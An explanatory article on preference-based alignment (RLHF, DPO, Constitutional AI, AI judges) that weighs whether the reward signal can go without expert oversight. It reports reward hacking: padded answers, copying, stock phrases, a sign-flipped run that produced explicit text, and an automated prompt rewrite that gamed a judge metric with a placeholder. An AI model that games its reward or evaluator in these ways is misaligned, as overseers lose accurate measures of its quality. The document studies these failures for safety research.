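# Can preference-based alignment be automated end to end without expert oversight of the reward signal?

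## The preference-training pipeline and the people in it

Preference-based alignment methods shape a language model's behaviour using judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers apply them after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. A pretrained model continues a prompt in whatever way its corpus makes likely, which is often not what the user wanted. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model to predict such choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.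 Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

In that project, people did all the engineering and nearly all the judging. AI systems can now do some or all of both kinds of work, which raises the question of what happens to the training signal when skilled people stop checking it.

### From one comparison to a trained model

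A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a labeller judged better. For example, Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose one response says that the pumpkin will burst. The other, close to what InstructGPT actually wrote, says that nobody can predict the outcome accurately and goes through the relevant factors of size, weight, density and distance. The labeller reads both and marks the better one. In practice, InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts.

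The next step is to fit a reward model, a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two responses have equal rewards, the chance that a labeller picks A is 50%. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%; at 2 points it is 88%, and at 3 points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ is the response the labeller chose and $l$ is the other. If the reward model puts the blunt pumpkin answer one point ahead and the labeller chose it too, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose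 the hedging answer, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Because the loss depends only on the difference between rewards, adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

The reward model then takes the labeller's place. The language model under training, called the policy because it amounts to a rule for producing responses, answers a prompt; the reward model scores the answer; and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, and one reward model of 6 billion parameters did the scoring for policies of up to 175 billion. The quantity that training maximises is

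$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, normally the model that the policy started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single response the cost is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made it. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, a response that has become a hundred times likelier costs 0.09 reward points.

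According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), this KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those on which the reward model was fitted. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), includes samples from a policy trained for cheerful prose without the penalty. The samples are strings of repeated words and word fragments.

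The penalty is weaker than it looks, however. The policy that exactly maximises the objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A policy trained all the way to that optimum would produce almost nothing except what the reward model scores highest. Real runs stop well before. When Ziegler and colleagues compared a trained policy with the computed optimum on a test task, they still found a significant gap after two million training samples. The length of the run therefore restrains the policy as well as $\beta$ does.

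### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can reach the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, solves the formula for the optimal policy for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt and far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly:

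$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The size of the update depends on how wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting. Training uses a fixed set of pairs and does not require the policy to generate text.

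DPO still has a reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference, and the reference model still constrains the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss. People still choose $\beta$, the reference model and the preference data. In RLHF, an engineer can also run a finished reward model over test responses and reject it before any policy trains on it. DPO removes that stage because it learns the reward and the policy together.

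### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Either way, training increases a proxy reward (the score it can compute) in the hope of increasing the true reward (the quality the developers want). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two the proxy gap. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it, for example by giving longer answers that are no better or agreeing with a user who is wrong. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores and good answers go together early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score follows superficial signs of quality.

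Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how severe the failure must be. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Language models choose their actions at random according to a set of probabilities. Across all policies of this kind, a proxy and a true reward can meet the condition only if one of them is constant, which would make it useless for training. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't determine whether a particular training run will go wrong.

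*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true goal is short commutes, and a controller counts as reward hacking if it does worse than ordinary human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $J_r$ is the expected true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy by the proxy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base policy, and describes it as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. In preference training, the natural base policy is the model before policy optimisation,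 so the test is whether training made the model worse overall by the true reward. Applying the test requires an estimate of the true reward, but the training loop computes only the proxy.

### What experts decide

Much of that estimate has come from people. Expert oversight here means that people with the relevant skill inspect the reward signal (whatever score or verdict the policy is trained to increase) and can change it or stop the training. The early OpenAI papers describe these people's work in unusual detail.

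The pipeline begins with guidelines for the labellers, which Ouyang and colleagues wrote and then amended when they proved confusing. They also answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that InstructGPT is aligned partly to their own preferences. They told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluation. They also told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why the trained model hedged on the question about the pumpkin. If they are right, the labellers and the reward model both favoured what the instructions specified, and only someone who read the answers and knew the instructions' purpose could have traced the fault.

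Labels need checking too, as Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work on summarisation shows. They asked labellers to pick the best of four summaries. Two authors agreed on the pick about 60% of the time, and an author and a labeller only about 40%, while guessing would give 25%. The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and labellers could work fast by checking for copied text. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues trained each labeller, gave regular feedback and tracked agreement throughout. Their labellers chose between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more than the 73% on which the researchers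 agreed with one another.

Somebody has to read the responses that a reward favours. Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries of 30 posts and 30 news articles by hand. They found the copying model accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles, and a model trained on human-written summaries accurate on only 8 and 19. The copying that labellers preferred had made the summaries more accurate, which nobody could have learned from the preference scores alone.

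The next step is to choose the settings of the run. Ziegler and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and in other experiments varied it to keep the KL divergence at a chosen level. When InstructGPT's scores fell on public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues tried a higher $\beta$, which lowered the reward without fully restoring the scores. They had more success mixing pretraining text into the updates. Deciding when to stop also requires evidence from outside the reward model, because human preference for the responses can fall while the predicted reward still looks good, as Stiennon and colleagues found when they optimised too far.

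The last stage is approval. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and recruited a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training labels. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, which suggests that the model had not merely fitted one small team's preferences.

Inspecting a training run is of little use if the people doing it can't act on what they find. A change to Ziegler and colleagues' code once flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but because the KL penalty was flipped too, the model kept writing fluent English while it optimised for whatever labellers rated worst. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only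 that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which would have let any labeller halt the training.

### Three meanings of "automated"

Automating this pipeline can mean any of three changes. The first is automated labelling, in which an AI judge (a language model that labels or scores responses) replaces the contractors, often using a rubric that people wrote. The second is automated engineering, in which an AI agent takes over the researchers' design work by picking the data and the training method, setting $\beta$, running the experiment and deciding which result to keep. The third is removing the independent check, which is any test of the responses whose result does not come from the policy, the judge or the reward model in the loop.

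These changes can occur separately. A team could have AI do the labelling and the engineering and still have specialists read a sample of the final responses, or run tests that training never used as a reward. An all-human pipeline can also lack an independent check. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who had trained it, because good results would show only that the model had learned to please them. Experiments can test, task by task, whether AI is capable of the labelling and the engineering. Removing the independent check is the contested proposal, because a system could be very good at both jobs and still be wrong about its own reward.

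The case for automation starts with the time and money that human labelling takes. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one person to save money, and judged it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task it performs. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, the run had to pause whenever labelling fell behind, and the hurry made it harder to catch poor labellers before their work entered the reward model. People also cannot judge some responses well however much they are paid, such as a long proof or a large change to unfamiliar code. Stiennon and colleagues saw such tasks as the next target and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate them. Proponents of full automation can argue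 further that if experts do little better than chance on a class of responses, their approval adds delay and expense but hardly any information.

The case against full automation is that a closed loop can contain errors that nobody outside it can see. Wang and colleagues argue that an AI judge gives the policy a second-hand approximation of human values, including the judge's own blind spots, and that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. If a judge cannot distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one written in the same confident style, its labels will train the reward model to score the two alike, and policy optimisation will drift towards fabrication because it is easier. The reward will rise, and the same judge will give the finished model excellent grades however many times it repeats the evaluation. An AI engineer who tunes the run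 by those numbers will keep the settings that produce the most convincing fabrications. A mathematician reading a handful of the proofs might also miss the flaw, but her mistakes have different causes from the judge's, so she has some chance of catching what it cannot.

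## Replacing human annotators with AI judges

Automated labelling changes the source of the preference labels and can leave the rest of the pipeline as it was. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic used this approach to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness.

### Constitutional AI

The method starts with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback, so it will comply with dangerous requests. In the first phase, developers give it a prompt meant to draw out harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then ask the model to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. In the paper's example, the model first recommends a hacking app, then warns in its revision that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. Bai and colleagues collected four successive revisions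 per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, adding ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

The second phase introduces the AI judge. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, receives a few worked examples of the task, followed by the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). It then completes the phrase "The answer is:". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle asks for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

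The feedback model's label is a probability. It gives (A) and (B) each some probability of coming next, and the developers rescale the two so that they sum to one. If A ends up with probability $p$, the loss for the reward model is

$$-p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$. A label of 0.7 therefore pushes the two rewards towards a gap of 0.85 points, and a label of 0.99 towards a gap of 4.6. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When they had the feedback model reason step by step first, it usually reached a definite answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the target gap to 0.41 points or less. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

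The reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. However, the comparison favoured the AI labels, largely regardless of how well the AI judged, because it applied a standard that the human labellers had not used. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project whose instructions simply asked for the more harmless response, and workers had rewarded evasive refusals. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained their objections.

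Too much training also made the policy overly harsh, or led it to answer most harmful prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### AI labels against human labels

A fairer test changes only the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran one at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful and harmless dialogue. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the general name for training on an AI judge's preferences.

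Their judge was PaLM 2 L, a much larger model than the policy. For summaries, its prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gave the post and two candidate summaries. The judge wrote an explanation of which was better. The researchers added this explanation and the words "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, then recorded the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. They repeated this with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results. If the judge gave a summary 80% when it came first and 60% when it came second, the summary's label was 70%. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels for the same datasets, then used each to train a policy. Human raters compared both policies' outputs with those of a baseline, the model before reinforcement learning.

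| Verdict of human raters | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When raters compared the two policies' summaries directly, they chose each half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs about $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

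This is good evidence that AI labels can match those of ordinary annotators on tasks that ordinary readers can judge. It is weaker evidence that they can match those of experts, and Lee and colleagues write that trained human experts should remain the "gold standard" in fields such as medicine and law. They also report that the judge matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, slightly above the 73–77% agreement rate between people. But the comparison included only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and those were probably easier.

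People were also involved after the labelling. The researchers chose the final version of each policy by combining an AI judge's win rates with their own reading of a dozen examples. They noticed that trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops or spaces, possibly a form of reward hacking, and removed these characters before the human evaluation.

### The human input that remains

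AI feedback has since spread beyond preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers now use the same kind of judge to evaluate finished models and to score responses against rubrics during training. *AUTOALIGN* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that generates prompts, labels pairs and trains a model with one click. In its version of Constitutional AI, a model writes two responses and judges them itself, once in each order. The software keeps a pair only if the model picks the same response both times, then trains on those pairs with DPO. The full procedure raised a Mistral model's score on a safety benchmark from 0.54 to 0.86, though another automated judge produced the score.

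*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback may stop being informative as models approach human ability, and envisages a process in which humans "only bootstrap the system". Even so, a few early human decisions can greatly affect the result.

People write the principles that the AI judge applies. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a wider group should redevelop them. The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt used to label their training data. One prompt asked which summary was better, while the other defined a good summary and asked the judge to reason before choosing. The longer prompt raised the judge's agreement with human labels only from 76.1% to 78.0%, yet raters preferred the policy trained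 with it 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length.

Developers also choose the judge. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 171 pairs of AI judges and found that, on a single reading, two judges agreed on the better response an average of 76.7% of the time. Replacing one judge with another could therefore reverse almost a quarter of the labels, even if the principles stayed the same.

Automating the judge's prompt carries its own risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped producing ratings and the evaluation software recorded a default of 3 for everything. The system adopted the placeholder because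 these defaults were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96.

### How well judges agree with experts

Recent studies find that AI judges agree with experts on specialist material less often than early results on everyday text might suggest. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research proposals from 105 computer science researchers, who judged proposals in their own areas. They then tested 14 AI judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, on the same material. The judges matched the experts on overall quality in 59.5% to 72.6% of cases, compared with 50.6% for guessing. They did worst on feasibility, where only three judges scored above 60%. Chen and colleagues infer that judges have trouble spotting proposals that sound plausible but rest on weak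 methods.

Two experts who compared the same proposals agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. The best judge agreed with experts more often than that, although differences in how the two figures treat ties may explain part of the gap. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found something similar for AI-written research reports. Its judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between experts. That test had only ten pairs of reports, with five experts on each pair, and the 95% interval for the judge runs from 54% to 80%.

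Comparing an AI judge with the average of a group of experts can make the judge look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. But an average is easier to match than an individual, because personal quirks cancel out. If the experts are roughly interchangeable, one expert's scores should correlate with the average of the other fifteen at about 0.34. The judge's correlation is still higher, but the gap is about two-thirds as large as the one between the published figures.

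AI judges and human annotators also agree more often when the two options are further apart. *SABER-Math* (2026) tested a judge on which of two search results was more relevant to a mathematical query. The judge agreed with human annotators on 78.0% of 200 comparisons, and on 86.3% of those where the results were far apart in the overall ranking. Preference training often compares two responses from the same model, which tend to be close in quality and so hard to rank.

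### Random and systematic errors

An agreement rate counts a judge's errors but does not show whether they follow a pattern. Suppose that 90% of true preferences favour response A over response B, and that a careless labeller flips a fifth of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

With a hundred labels, the chance that B wins a majority is below one in a million. The reward model will learn a gap of about 1.05 points instead of 2.20, but it will still score A higher. Developers who know the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can recover the true share from the observed one, as $(0.74 - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which gives 0.9 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

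Suppose an AI judge always picks the longer response, and the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. This judge is right as often as the careless labeller, so an agreement rate cannot distinguish them. But the judge is wrong on every pair where the shorter response is better, and asking it again doesn't help because it always gives the same answer. A reward model that fits its labels perfectly has learned to measure length, and a policy trained on that reward will write longer responses whether or not they are better.

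*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with the textbook, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. More AI labels give a more precise estimate of the AI's probability but don't bring that probability closer to the human one. The review describes work that combines many biased AI labels with a small number of good human labels, which can reveal the bias because they don't come from the AI judge.

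Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote among eight AI judges matched human labels less well than a single small judge trained on human preferences did. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a more favourable study, in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human raters more closely than one large judge did. It also cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters. Repeatable scores are evidence of low random error, but a strongly biased judge can produce them too.

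### Known biases of AI judges

Position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the pair, is the easiest bias to deal with. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the largest judge chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Randomizing the order turns much of this bias into random error. Chen and colleagues retested 11 newer judges on 500 comparisons each with the proposals swapped, and the ranking of the systems barely changed, with a correlation of 0.942 between the two orders. However, preference training uses individual verdicts, which can flip without changing the ranking much.

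Length bias is harder to remove because length is a property of the response itself. When Chen and colleagues looked at systems of similar strength, the judges picked the longer proposal in 50.9% to 62.0% of clear verdicts, depending on the quality being judged. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a longer proposal can contain detail that experts value. Judges can also mistake polish for quality. Wahi found that they gave too much credit for tidy structure, conventional names and descriptive comments in code, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. Wahi rewrote the judge's rubric over six rounds, but the gains soon levelled off. Wahi's evidence is one engineer's field report, however, and a model produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code collections.

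Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 Preview with one based on human votes. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on the leaderboard it judged. A one-place difference for one model is weak evidence, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites other research that found the same preference, and later work that linked it to how familiar the text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge may also favour other models that write similarly.

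Li and colleagues tested directly for preference leakage, the extra credit a judge gives a student model because the judge is related to the model that produced the student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small student models on the answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the judge related to its opponent, its average is 50%, and the related judge's figure is 20% above that average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students being compared.

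| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, so the effect is not universal. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models labelled pairs for DPO instead of writing answers for the students to copy. Labelling pairs is closer to ordinary RLAIF, where the AI supplies preferences and the policy writes its own text.

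The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it is related to a response would not expose the problem. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove the responses' style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias came from style. A judge related to the model that labelled the training data is therefore a poor independent check, even if it is a different model.

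### Whether human labellers do any better

Supporters of AI labelling reply that people have biases too, and the evidence on length supports them. Chen and colleagues' experts picked the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons between similar systems, about the same range as the judges. Lee and colleagues' raters also seem to have rewarded length, because the RLAIF policy's win rate on summaries fell from 71% to 59% after correcting for it. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project rewarded evasive refusals so often that the model learned to produce them. Correcting a mistake like that with human labellers means collecting thousands of new labels, whereas developers who use an AI judge can rewrite a principle and rerun the judge.

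The reply is less convincing on leakage. Human labellers can be misled by a trained model's fluent but wrong answers, but they don't share its training data or write in its style. Different labellers also make different mistakes, and researchers can use their disagreements to spot a badly worded instruction or a hard class of prompts. A single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair. Bai and colleagues found that drawing on 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one throughout, so some variety in the labels helps. But only the questions varied, and the same feedback model answered all of them.

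## What a reward model learns from comparisons

Even with unlimited, correct labels, many rewards fit the comparisons equally well, and some of them would train bad policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this partial identifiability in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Choosing among these rewards has to depend on something other than the comparisons.

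### What comparisons leave open

One ambiguity is the prompt-only shift. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding an amount $b(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the fit to the data unchanged. The shift doesn't affect the optimal policy either, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. But because $b(x)$ can differ between prompts, scores for different prompts are not comparable. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 1, and an engineer who discards every training example below a fixed score may mostly be discarding certain prompts.

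The size of the reward gaps between responses has more serious effects. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write responses A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1. All three rewards below rank A above B and B above C.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Optimal policy's probabilities for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% |

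The second reward is twice the first, so it produces the same policy as the first with $\beta$ halved. In general, multiplying a reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, because the optimal policy depends only on $r/\beta$. The third reward shrinks one gap and widens the other, which no change of $\beta$ can undo. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) makes the general point that two reward models can rank every pair alike and still induce different policies.

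A ranking of responses isn't even enough to determine which of two policies is better. A policy that always writes B earns 1 point under the first reward and 1.9 under the third, while one that writes A half the time and C the other half earns 1 under both.

Labellers' inconsistency can supply the missing information, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns the share of people who choose A over B into a gap between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that these noisy comparisons determine the reward more tightly than error-free ones, which reveal only the order. But the proof assumes that labellers make mistakes exactly as often as the formula predicts, and that the data contain every pair many times. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label, so its reward model had to infer the share of people who would choose each response from similar pairs.

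If an AI judge always gives the same verdict on a pair of responses, its labels don't show how far apart the two rewards should be. With perfectly consistent labels, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards widen, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops. Soft labels, which record the judge's probabilities, restore a scale based on the judge's confidence. Constitutional AI set this scale partly by hand by limiting those probabilities.

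Some training algorithms remove the reward's scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any shift that depends only on the prompt and any constant multiplier, but it can also magnify trivial differences. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response gets the same normalised score whether it leads by 3 points or by 0.01, so a slight length bias can determine the update when the responses are otherwise equal.

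The most troublesome ambiguity arises when two features always occur together. For example, the responses in a dataset might differ only in how many correct points they make, with each point taking 50 words. A reward of 1 per correct point and a reward of 0.02 per word then give every response the same score, as does any weighted average of the two. The two rewards differ only when a policy adds, say, 200 words of padding, which earns nothing under the first and 4 points under the second. The comparisons fit both rewards equally well, so what the model learns depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

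Real datasets contain some short responses that were preferred to longer ones, so the effects of length and quality can usually be separated. An engineer can separate them more clearly by adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in length, but must first suspect that length is affecting the reward.

### Low error and a bad policy

A reward model can be very accurate on its data and still train a bad policy. Suppose all responses to a prompt deserve the same reward, except for one kind that makes up a thousandth of the data and deserves 1 point less. The reward model scores everything correctly except this kind, which it places 0.2 points above the rest. Its average error is 0.0012 points. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, however, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the data came from the reference model, the optimal policy writes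 the bad kind 96% of the time.

The condition for avoiding this is coverage. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $r$ the true one, $D$ the distribution of responses in the data and $\pi$ the trained policy, then for any prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\,|\hat r - r|, \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y|x)}{D(y|x)}$$

In the example, $C$ is about 957, so the bound allows an average error of up to 1.15 points under the new policy, which is the error that occurs. A low error on the data guarantees a good policy only if the error is small relative to $1/C$. The data must also cover the best available policy, or the reward model could underrate excellent responses and training would never find them. These conditions are hard to meet for language models. If a policy makes each of 100 successive words twice as likely as the data did, $C$ is at least $2^{100}$, or about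 $10^{30}$.

Formal guarantees for RLHF have similar conditions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes earlier bounds that depend on a "concentrability coefficient", which measures how well the data cover the target policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite several works on the mismatch between the data used to assess a reward and the responses a trained policy produces, including *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2025).

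Collecting more of the same data may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent the human reward exactly. Given unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, training finds the best approximation of that reward for those responses. As the policy changes, a different approximation becomes best, but the reward model does not change. The process may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

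### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for errors of this kind. Four are recent. Three of these are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including one that led RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard, and the other is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

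The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution of about 170 words and an incorrect one of about 180. A language model then padded the correct solution to about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
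|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model did no better than chance on solutions of similar length, and it only appeared to do well on the padded ones because of their length. The newer models have the opposite bias and often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them from rewarding verbosity.

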